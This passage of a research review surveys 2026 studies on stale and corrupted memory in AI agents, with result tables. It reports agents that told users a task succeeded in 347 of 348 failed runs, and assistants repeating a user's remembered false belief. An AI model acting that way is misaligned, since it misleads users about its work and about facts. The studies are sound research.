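A more serious limitation is that all the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model. Using one model made the comparison fair, but the scores may be a poor guide to how the same products perform on current models. *StaleBench* (2026) suggests that the choice of model matters. With a larger model, Mem0's update operation rewrote the old memory with the current value, whereas with a smaller one it relabelled the memory but left the outdated text in place.

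### Newer models and outside tests

The strongest evidence for CUPMEM comes from *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that develops a competing method. The paper adapts STALE's propagated conflicts to a team of five agents. One agent leaves, the others change the shared records, and the first agent returns with its old memories. The TRACE method checks those memories when the agent rejoins.

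On 60 of these cases, with the much larger Qwen3.5-122B as the base model, CUPMEM scored 81% overall and 75% on planning, while TRACE scored 59% overall and 60% on planning. GPT-4o-mini may therefore explain much of CUPMEM's weakness in planning, although the change of setting could also have raised the score. CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case, roughly nine times as many as the simpler memory systems.

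In the larger comparison, which left out CUPMEM, the study's plain baseline scored 70% on the adapted conflicts with Gemini 3 Flash, 28% with Qwen3.5-122B and 22% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. TRACE raised these scores to 89%, 52% and 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer and larger than Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 46% on propagated conflicts in STALE, so the adapted task is probably easier and the 70% is not a sign of progress since the original test. Neither study covers the models that led the field in late 2026.

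According to *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory succeeded 75.1% of the time on an internal test of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes changes that users never stated.

### When the user states the change outright

Plainly stated changes are much easier to handle. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89% correct answers on simple updates with a store that kept only the latest value for each fact, compared with 58% for one that kept every statement. Yadav's MemStrata follows a similar rule, but any such rule depends on the system recognising that two statements concern the same fact. When Xiong, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MemStrata and tested it on propagated conflicts, it scored 29% with Qwen, against 28% for the plain baseline. With Gemini it did worse than the baseline.

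Keeping both the outdated and the current fact in memory can mislead a model even when it has been told how to choose between them. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Each prompt had four statements. One version contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact.

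| Correct answers to 74 questions | Outdated fact absent | Outdated fact present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 of the new errors repeated the outdated value. The current fact was in the prompt every time, as in the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues with old Wikipedia passages. The comparison is unusually well controlled because only one statement changed, but the outdated value had an extra advantage because the updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. For example, the memory first correctly listed Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may have answered "Beaumarchais" partly because they had learned about him in training.

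Common knowledge alone did not cause the errors, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the prompt did not mention Beaumarchais. It may still have made the old statement more persuasive. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names to separate the two effects. Surface features of a note can also affect how often models follow it, and *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) measures these separately.

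More retrieved text made the problem worse. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B and 100 questions, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved statements rose from 64 to 512 tokens. The retrieved text always included the latest fact, along with the outdated one if it existed. The additional statements seem to have made it harder for the model to choose between them.

An assistant that rewrites its own notes can avoid keeping both the old and current values of a fact, but it may lose the current one. Patel tested this with 78 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory. Models either read the relevant conversations in full, usually two per question, or read them one at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% with the full conversations to 77% with the note,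 and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 82% to 63%.

GPT-5.4 scored 92% on LongMemEval but 15.7% on STALE, with the full text available in both. Users in LongMemEval generally state the new value, and the model had to read roughly two conversations instead of 50. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Patel describes the loss from note-taking as a specific failure to keep up with changes, but the experiment had no questions about facts that stayed the same. The notes may simply have been too short. When asked where Rachel had moved to, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Forgetting this fact is less dangerous than giving Rachel's old address, because the user can see that the answer is missing.

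Patel tested whether the notes were too short by giving GPT-4.1-mini longer histories and more room for notes. Its accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% with about two conversations to 28% with about 48, and stayed at 28% when it could write 24 times as much. The longer notes changed every answer, but four improved and four got worse. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate benefit from longer notes.

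Patel also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented conversations, with a reward for answering with the current value. The model then answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly, up from 7. This result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the gain.

### When the old fact should stay

Every question in STALE concerns a fact that has expired. An assistant that doubted everything it remembered would do well on the direct and presupposing questions, but it would be useless to a cyclist whose leg was fine. CUPMEM's scores therefore do not show how often it retires facts that are still true. Selecting or training assistants on these scores alone would risk a Goodhart failure, because an assistant can score higher by doubting more, whether or not the doubt is justified.

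A different test in *TRACE* shows that overall accuracy can be badly misleading. It measured separately whether returning agents kept valid information and whether they rejected outdated information. An agent that restarted with an empty memory rejected everything outdated but kept nothing valid. With Qwen3.5-122B, that agent still had an overall accuracy of 96%, compared with 94% for an agent using TRACE, which kept 96% of the valid information and rejected 99% of the outdated information.

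*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) tested CUPMEM on patients' records. The study compared eight memory systems, including its own, on four sets of questions, with two models giving the answers. CUPMEM scored lowest in seven of the eight comparisons. This does not prove that CUPMEM discards too much, because its scheme of everyday facts was a poor fit for medical records.

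Clinical questions are also often about the past, so an assistant may need last year's dose even though it would be a stale answer to a question about today's treatment. On one of the four sets, Haghifam and colleagues' own system scored 85 with access to expired facts and 54 without it.

MemConflict tests several situations in which a newer statement should not replace an older one. Tao and colleagues simulated conversations with 12 users over four years. Some facts changed, such as where a user lived. Others, such as a birthplace, could not change, but a later conversation gave a false one. Preferences could depend on circumstances. For example, a user might drink coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table shows four of the six systems.

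| Correct answers | Fact changed | Later statement false | Preference depends on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |

LangMem was the best at following real changes and among the worst at resisting false ones. MemOS had the highest average, though one of the paper's authors also led the development of MemOS. The test had only 12 simulated users, so small differences between the systems mean little.

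The birthplace questions are also more ambiguous than the answer key makes them appear. A user who mentions being born in one city and later names another could be correcting the first statement. Asking the user would be sensible, but only the first city is scored as right in the benchmark.

A stored belief can also be false from the start. Xiang and colleagues call it memory-induced sycophancy when an assistant favours a user's remembered views over the evidence. In their example, the user once said that a teacher claimed the Great Wall was visible from space, and the assistant repeats the claim from memory when the user later asks a neutral factual question.

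Models were asked factual questions with and without a memory of the user's mistaken belief in the prompt. Adding the memory lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of its answers that matched the false belief from 24.3% to 52.3%. A rule for retiring outdated facts would not have helped, because nothing about the user had changed.

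## When a stale note contradicts a current record

An assistant that has only old conversations must infer whether a fact about its user has expired. Many agents can also check a current record, such as a calendar or a supplier database, and must choose between the record and their own notes when the two disagree. *The Memory Trust Gap*, by two researchers at PayPal, measures how often language models choose the outdated note, what makes them choose it and what prevents it.

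### The room-booking test

In one scenario, an agent has to name the room for a meeting. The calendar correctly lists Room B, but a note in the agent's memory lists Room A. The researchers ran each scenario in four versions: with no memory, with a correct note, with an outdated note, and with both notes.

They generated 300 such scenarios from 33 templates, including some about airlines and departure gates. Half of the scenarios form the Safety suite, where the prompt contains a current record with the right answer. The other half form the Benefit suite, where the prompt omits that record, so memory is the only source. The model chooses from three options, and software compares the choice with an answer key.

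The study measures stale-value reliance, which is the share of trials in which the model acts on the outdated value, and the change in accuracy from the no-memory baseline. A model that follows a stale note every time can lose little accuracy if it would only have guessed without the note, but it loses all its accuracy if it would have been right.

### When memory was the only source

The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. These are the results without a current record.

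| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no memory | 37% | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| Accuracy with a correct note | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliance on a stale note | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy change with a stale note (points) | −33 | −35 | −35 | −37 |
| Reliance with both notes in memory | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The models had no better answer available than the note, though the researchers describe their high reliance on it as over-trust. If a user asks for their usual airline and the only note names United, booking United is sensible. Asking the user first might be safer, but the test gave no credit for that. Following stale notes lost the third or so of answers that the models would have guessed correctly. In this format, following the note beats guessing as long as more than about 37% of notes are current.

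In the trials with both notes, the two smaller models followed the outdated note half the time, and the larger ones almost never did. Something in the prompt, perhaps the wording or order of the notes, must have helped the larger models choose.

Letting the models reason at length before answering did not reduce their reliance on a stale note. Reliance stayed at 1.00 for the 8B model and rose from 0.92 to 0.99 for the smallest. But the researchers report this comparison only for the Benefit suite, where the prompt contained no current value for the models to find.

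### When the prompt also contained the right answer

All four models were right at least 98% of the time when they had a current record and no memory, so a large loss of accuracy has to come from the note. The researchers started with a plain stale note and made it more plausible in three steps, partly by making it look newer. The table shows how much the models relied on the stale value.

| | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
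|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 8B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The 8B model's accuracy fell from 100% with the plain note to zero with the most plausible one, which it followed every time. The smaller models were the easiest to mislead at the first level, and the larger ones were at the second and third.

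### Label, date, source and position

To find out which features of a stale note mattered, the researchers independently varied four: whether it had a heading that marked it as notes, whether its date was older or newer than the current record's, whether its source was plain or official-sounding, and whether it came last or first. This gives 16 versions of every scenario. The effect of a feature is the average reliance across the eight versions that have it minus the average across the eight that don't.

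| Effect on reliance (percentage points) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated newer than the record | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date had by far the largest effect on the two larger models. In a further test, reliance on the stale note jumped as soon as it was dated one day later than the record, then levelled off. The larger models were also better at reading the dates correctly, which suggests that a model has to understand a date to be misled by it, though the researchers did not establish this.

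Each effect in the table is an average over the other three features, so the table doesn't show how the features combine. The jump at one day disappeared when the note kept its heading. A false date therefore caused much of its harm in notes that had lost the heading identifying what they were. Notes can also lose that heading when an agent rewrites its memory.

Size alone may not explain the pattern. The four models also differ in training, and in three Llama models the effect of a newer date was 6 points at 1B, 53 at 3B and 41 at 8B. The reversal for position did not recur in the Llama models either. Placing the note first had no clear effect on the smallest model and reduced reliance in the other two.

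### Trusting a false date

Following the newer of two entries is a good rule if the dates are accurate. A person who saw a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday naming a different room might well go to the room in the note. The prompt presented the calendar entry as current context, which was a reason to prefer it, but the note's later date suggested that the meeting had moved. The reliance of 1.00 therefore partly measures trust in a false timestamp. It does not show that the 8B model generally prefers memory to current evidence, because the model ignored the plain note.

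A date can also mislead when nobody has forged it. In the Harlow case, a model that compared dates would rank the agent's record of the October shipment, which repeats the old address, above Harlow's September email. The record's date is correct, but it shows when the shipment was made, not when anyone checked the address.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of date. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and a collection date, the day on which software fetched the copy. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older page named the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins. In one condition, the newer page had a collection date of 16 July and the older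 page 17 July. In the other, the researchers swapped only these two dates.

Across 595 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points, even though fetching an old page later does not update its text. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped, as accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages.

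The models seem to have made these errors by favouring whichever page had a date matching the one in the question, which is harder to justify than following the newer of two notes. A preference for the newest date cannot explain the errors, because the models did worst when the newer page had the later collection date.

Stronger models did much better. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the swap changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Reasoning before answering may partly explain this, since it cut the loss for one Qwen model from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even with reasoning. These results don't show how the strongest models would handle the room-booking test, because Oh and colleagues always included the true revision dates, which gave the models enough information to find the right answer. In the room-booking test, the only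 date on the note was the misleading one.

Models can also give dates too little weight. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, took 50 official recommendations or rules that had later changed. They showed models the old document and varied only the supposed date of the question, setting it before or after the change. This made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly for both dates in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases with this information in prose and in all 50 with it in a table.

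The two studies are compatible. In the room-booking test, a model could compare the dates of two entries. With only one document, a model cannot tell from the date of writing whether anyone has since withdrawn the advice. For the purchasing agent, "valid until September" would be a more useful label than "written in March".

Even a strong model can drop a correct answer when the only document it is given is outdated. GPT-5.5 did so on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. In smaller models, adding a prompt instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's built-in knowledge roughly doubled the effect. The share of correct answers overturned by an outdated document rose from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 66% for a Llama model.

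### Labelling the notes or removing the stale one

*The Memory Trust Gap* compares three ways of presenting the same conflict. The first gives the model both items without labels, the second adds the source and date of each, and the third removes the stale item before the prompt reaches the model.

| Accuracy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
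| Both items, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Stale item removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Giving the source and date helped every model, but only the larger two reached 90% or more. Removing the stale item worked for all four. However, the researchers already knew which item was stale, and a deployed system would have to find out. The removal figures therefore show how well the models do once the stale item has been identified and removed.

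The effect of other remedies also depended on the model. Marking the current item as authoritative lowered reliance on a stale note dated one day later by 42 points for the 4B model and 33 for the 8B model, but by 6 points for the smallest model and not at all for the 1.7B model. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the stale note, probably because that note looked like the newest source.

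*StaleBench* provides separate evidence for removing outdated statements. It covers 892 facts that changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for. In one comparison, two memory policies ranked the same statement first for every question, but one had removed outdated versions from the store and the other had kept them. When the prompt showed no dates, keeping them lowered the accuracy of the two models that read the results by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. Sorting the top results by date put a current statement first for about 93% of questions, but the outdated version nearly always remained among the top five.

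An outdated fact is harder to find and remove when names vary. A policy that matched names returned the current fact first for 97% of questions when every statement used a person's full name, but for 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A purchasing agent would face the same problem if a supplier appeared as "Harlow Castings" in one email and "Harlow" in the next. If the agent matched names too loosely, it could overwrite the supplier's address with that of Harlow Coatings.

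Another option is to let ordinary code make the final choice. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, recommend that a language model pick out the relevant statements and that code then apply a known rule, such as taking the latest version. Using code for this step improved accuracy only slightly. The main advantages are that the same statements always lead to the same decision, an auditor can check which statement the code selected, and a developer can change the rule for questions about the past. But code that takes the latest version will always rely on the recorded dates, even when they are false.

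Date-based search has the same limitation. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by age, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated documents.

### Documents and the earlier experiments

These results are not specific to memory. In a control experiment, *The Memory Trust Gap* presented the same wrong statement as a memory, a document or an earlier message, again with a current record in the prompt.

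| Trials in which the model followed the wrong statement | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as a document | 61.8% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Presented as a memory | 30.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Presented as an earlier message | 21.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.2% |

The three smaller models followed the document more often than the memory, although the difference at 4B was tiny. At 8B, the difference was not significant.

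Earlier research on knowledge conflicts focused on documents that contradict what a model learned in training. Some studies made false documents by swapping one name for another, which could produce a text calling London the US capital and home of the Washington Monument. Models tended to reject such texts. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead. When those passages were the only evidence, GPT-4 kept its original answer 9% of the time, excluding cases where it was uncertain. When it was given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept the answer 65% of the time. Models also tended to give the answer that most passages supported, and the order of the passages affected most models' answers.

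In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models. Within a family, larger models were more likely to give up their original answer when they saw evidence for both sides. When the contradicting passage came last, Llama 2 kept its answer 56% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 39% at 70 billion. So there was already evidence that size does not protect a model. However, the benchmark's conflicts over time used invented claims about the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035, rather than facts that had once been true. The room-booking test also removes training knowledge from the conflict, since no model has learned where a fictional user's meeting is.

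### Agents that call working tools

The room-booking test gave the models the calendar as text in the prompt, so they did not have to decide whether to consult it, interpret a tool's output or recover from a mistake. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models with working tools. They built small calendar, task-list and email services and changed one detail of each without telling the agent.

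In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The tool definition in the agent's prompt showed the new name, but the agent wrote "attendees" again for the next meeting. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

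When the documentation was complete, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%, even though they could have found the current documentation with one search. In at most 6% of runs, they looked it up before acting. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported success.

These agents made stale-memory errors without being misled by a false date, so trust in timestamps is not the only cause of such errors. Experience was useful as long as the tools stayed the same. When the documentation didn't say what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. The services in this test gave no error message when an agent used the old form, and agents might recover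 more often if a service rejected the request.

Agents can also fail to act on a correct memory. In a small test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory search returned the latest value in 55 episodes, but the tool-using agents acted on it in only 30 of them. Telling agents to trust memory less in general would make this problem worse.

### A map with new holes in it

In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), trusting an old note could end the task. The agents play FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a 64-cell grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The agent has a note about every cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The game then turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice. At every step, the agent sees the whole current grid, so its current record is always complete and correct.

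The table shows how often agents died when the changes were clustered in one part of the grid and the agents read the grid as text. Agents had no notes, all the old notes, or only the notes left after the model removed those it judged outdated. The model reviewed the 64 notes either in one pass or in batches of ten.

| Runs ending in death | No notes | All notes | Filtered in one pass | Filtered in batches |
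|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Old notes made GPT-4o 2.7 times as likely to die. In one game, it followed a note into a new hole on its ninth move. When the filter removed that note, it took a detour and reached the goal. With no notes, it stayed alive but ran out of moves. Across all runs without notes, GPT-4o reached the goal in only 29% and ran out of moves in about 43%, so its death rate was lower partly because it often used up its moves without committing to a route.

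GPT-4o, a model from 2024, died in more than a quarter of runs even with an accurate map and no notes. GLM-5.1 provides more convincing evidence of harm from the notes, because it rarely died without them but died in more than a fifth of runs with them. When the grid changed during play, however, GLM did slightly better with all its old notes than with none.

The grid already shows the agent everything, so the notes can't add any information. The test therefore measures how much harm stale notes can do, but not whether filtered notes are worth keeping when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Better filtering would probably not have prevented the remaining deaths. When Sun and Zhang gave GPT-4o's filter perfect knowledge of which notes were stale, its success rate did not improve detectably.

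Filtering also depends on reading the current record correctly. When the researchers showed the same grids as pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus recognised stale notes almost as well as it had from text, but GLM-5.1 nearly stopped recognising them. GLM-5.1 flagged as stale 4.5% of the "safe" notes about cells that were now holes and 5.0% of those about cells that were still safe, so its judgements hardly depended on the picture. In one case, it described a dark hole as clearly light blue, the colour of ice.

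GLM stated a confidence of 1.0 for all 6,400 of these judgements, so a filter based on confidence would have caught none of the errors. Scores were also not comparable across models. The researchers asked models to score how likely a note was to be outdated, from 0 to 1. About 80% of the notes that GPT-4o scored at 0.6 were outdated, compared with only about 35% of those that Claude scored at 0.6.

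On a real robot, even a model that uses its cameras properly can't always tell whether a memory is stale. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot look for objects it had seen before, such as a red stool. If the model didn't detect the stool when the robot returned, someone might have moved it, or the model might have missed it. In some tests, the record of failed detections was identical whether the researchers had removed the object or left it in place. When the robot looked again from the same spot, the model often made the same mistake.

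Their system therefore stops sending the robot to a remembered place after a failed check, but it keeps the memory and does not treat the object as gone. Further misses from nearly the same position do not count as new evidence, and a later sighting restores the memory. In three matched trials, a system that kept no record of earlier failed checks chose the old location every time, while theirs chose to explore elsewhere. The trials compared only the choice of destination, so they do not show that the robot would have found the objects sooner.

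## Memories that get worse as the agent rewrites them

An agent that keeps rewriting its notes can make them wrong, even when the facts they describe haven't changed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their notes to learn from experience.

These agents work in a loop. After each task, a language model condenses the log of what the agent read and did into a short lesson. The model then revises the whole memory by adding, merging, editing or deleting lessons, and the agent reads the revised lessons before its next task.

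In the Harlow case, the purchasing agent might return a pump to a supplier that requires a returns number, and write the lesson "This supplier needs a returns number before the courier comes". After a few rewrites, the lesson becomes "Get a returns number before the courier comes", and the agent delays a return to Harlow while it waits for a number that Harlow never issues.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues had already found that agents get worse when they learn from their own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ruled out that cause in several of their tests by using only successful logs or supplying the correct solutions.

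### Usefulness rises, then falls

WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Zhang and colleagues tested a small version of GPT-5.4 there with Agent Workflow Memory, a published method that turns logs into reusable lists of steps. The model's success rate was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples, but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. The raw logs from 128 examples were still useful when the researchers put them directly in the prompt.

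A single bad lesson can cause much of the harm. In a related test, the method distilled 128 perfect purchases into eight lessons. The eighth was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". When the researchers deleted only that lesson, the small GPT-5.4 model made 14 perfect purchases in 50 tasks instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini made 23 instead of 18. Both turned pages less than half as often. The researchers ran each version once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

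A good memory can also become less useful as a model rewrites it. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons that let a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters complete 41 of 48 tasks. A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times as it read additional logs of successful attempts. With the final version, the Qwen model completed 22 tasks, compared with 19 when it had no memory.

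Of the 38 notes in the final memory, 21 opened with nearly the same advice to light the target with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 tasks involved the lamp. Two notes were identical. The memory had also lost the useful tip that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

### How a correct lesson becomes a faulty one

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three causes: wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting.

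Wrong grouping happens when the model merges tasks that have little in common. The researchers studied it with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. In one run, GPT-5.4 went ten times through 19 puzzles from six families, updating its memory after each puzzle. It ended up with a single lesson, which was to find the frame, keep the shapes inside it and hollow them out.

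A new puzzle required only removing everything in one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson in its prompt, it wrote a program that looked for a frame, returned an empty grid and failed all ten.

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies, as in the example of the returns number. ExpeL, another published method, keeps a list of rules and counts votes for each. One rule began as specific advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another, and had 28 votes. After 200 rounds of rewriting, it had 99 votes but began "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to help with any task. The software added a vote at every edit and never reset the count when the meaning changed, so most of the votes were for earlier versions of the rule. Anyone who used votes to measure confidence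 would have trusted the vague version more than the specific one.

Overfitting is the opposite problem. When the researchers kept giving the agent puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, one overly narrow note was to test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it, although the next task may use a substance with another name.

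### The puzzles GPT-5.4 had already solved

The paper's best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it distil them into lessons. When it processed all the solutions together, its accuracy stayed at or near 100%. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, accuracy fell to about 54% by the tenth pass. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles it failed, but the body of the paper gives it as the share it solved.)

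The starting figure of 100% exaggerates this fall, because the researchers chose only puzzles the model had already solved. A model with an even chance of solving each of 38 puzzles will solve about 19 at the first attempt. If it tries those 19 again, still without memory, it will solve only nine or ten, and its accuracy will seem to have dropped from 100% to about 50%.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured this effect on other tasks. When they took tasks that an agent had solved in at least two of three attempts and reran them without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the time. They also examined 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. Using a language model as judge, they traced 52% of these failures to a memory item the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest.

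Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated the test. Over ten runs with the 19 puzzles, accuracy averaged 55.8% when the model updated its memory after each puzzle and 70.0% when it processed all the solutions together. They then expanded the test to all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory.

| 33 puzzles, ten runs | No memory | After one pass | After ten passes |
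|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 58.5% | 55.1% | 38.5% |
| Puzzles solved at least once | 33 | 22 | 20 |

The fall from 58.5% to 38.5% is a fairer estimate than the fall from 100%. If GPT-5.4 could reliably solve the original 19 puzzles, they would all have qualified for the larger set and raised its average to at least 79%. Even 58.5% may be slightly too high, because the puzzles in the larger set were also selected for having been solved. But the drop from 55.1% to 38.5% happened after the selection, so selection cannot explain it.

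Chance can't explain why GPT-5.4 never solved 13 of the puzzles after ten passes, either. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The average also hides that the lessons from the first pass helped with some puzzles and ruined others. After that pass, GPT-5.4 could no longer solve 11 puzzles, so to average 55.1% overall it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, more often than before.

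### How small losses add up

Repeated rewriting is risky even when each rewrite is nearly perfect. Suppose every rewrite spoils 1% of the facts that are still correct and repairs none. After n rewrites, the share still correct is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten rewrites and 61% after 50. In a memory with 1,000 supplier details, no single rewrite would spoil more than ten, but nearly 400 would be wrong after 50.

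Measured losses are less regular. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then undo each edit, which should restore the original. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them again. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two edits and 71.5% after 20. If every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, the final score would have been about 56%, so the loss slowed. Most of it came from a few severe errors. These were ordinary documents, so the rates may not carry over to agents' memories.

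A memory can also collapse in a single rewrite. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano had built up 50 notes by its 168th rewrite. In the next rewrite, it merged them all into one ten-step procedure. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 37 tasks with the 50 notes and 24 with the merged procedure.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues separated three possible sources of harm: writing the first lesson, seeing old lessons while writing new ones, and editing old lessons. They gave GPT-5.4 the same solved puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could see or do during an update. The table shows its accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates, one per solved puzzle.

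| What the agent did with each solved puzzle | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6% |
| Wrote a lesson and could edit old ones | 43.2% |
| Added a lesson with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added a lesson and could delete old ones, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added a lesson without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the puzzle and its correct program | 76.6% |

Editing lessons seems to do harm, while deleting them helps. Showing the agent its old lessons also hurt in this test, probably because errors in them influenced the new ones. But when the agent processed eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and the duplicate lessons no longer fit in the prompt.

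The researchers attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when the model writes the first lesson. Much of the gap may instead come from replacing programs with prose. When the agent kept its solved examples in ordinary language, its accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons the model wrote without seeing the old ones.

Fewer, larger updates also helped. With 32 puzzles per update, accuracy ended at 59.0%, higher than at either earlier checkpoint, so it does not always decline.

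It is less clear whether agents should decide for themselves when to consolidate. According to the abstract, agents given this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. In the ten-run repeats, however, they scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%) but lower with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

### Newer models that manage their own memory

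Some of these failures involved small models or rigid methods. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave four newer models control of their memory through OpenCode, a program for running coding agents. The models could freely inspect, revise and delete notes, and they had the largest reasoning budget available. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles the models solved.

| | No memory | At the peak | After 400 steps |
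|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models ended below their peaks, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended below where they had started. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved more puzzles than it had without memory.

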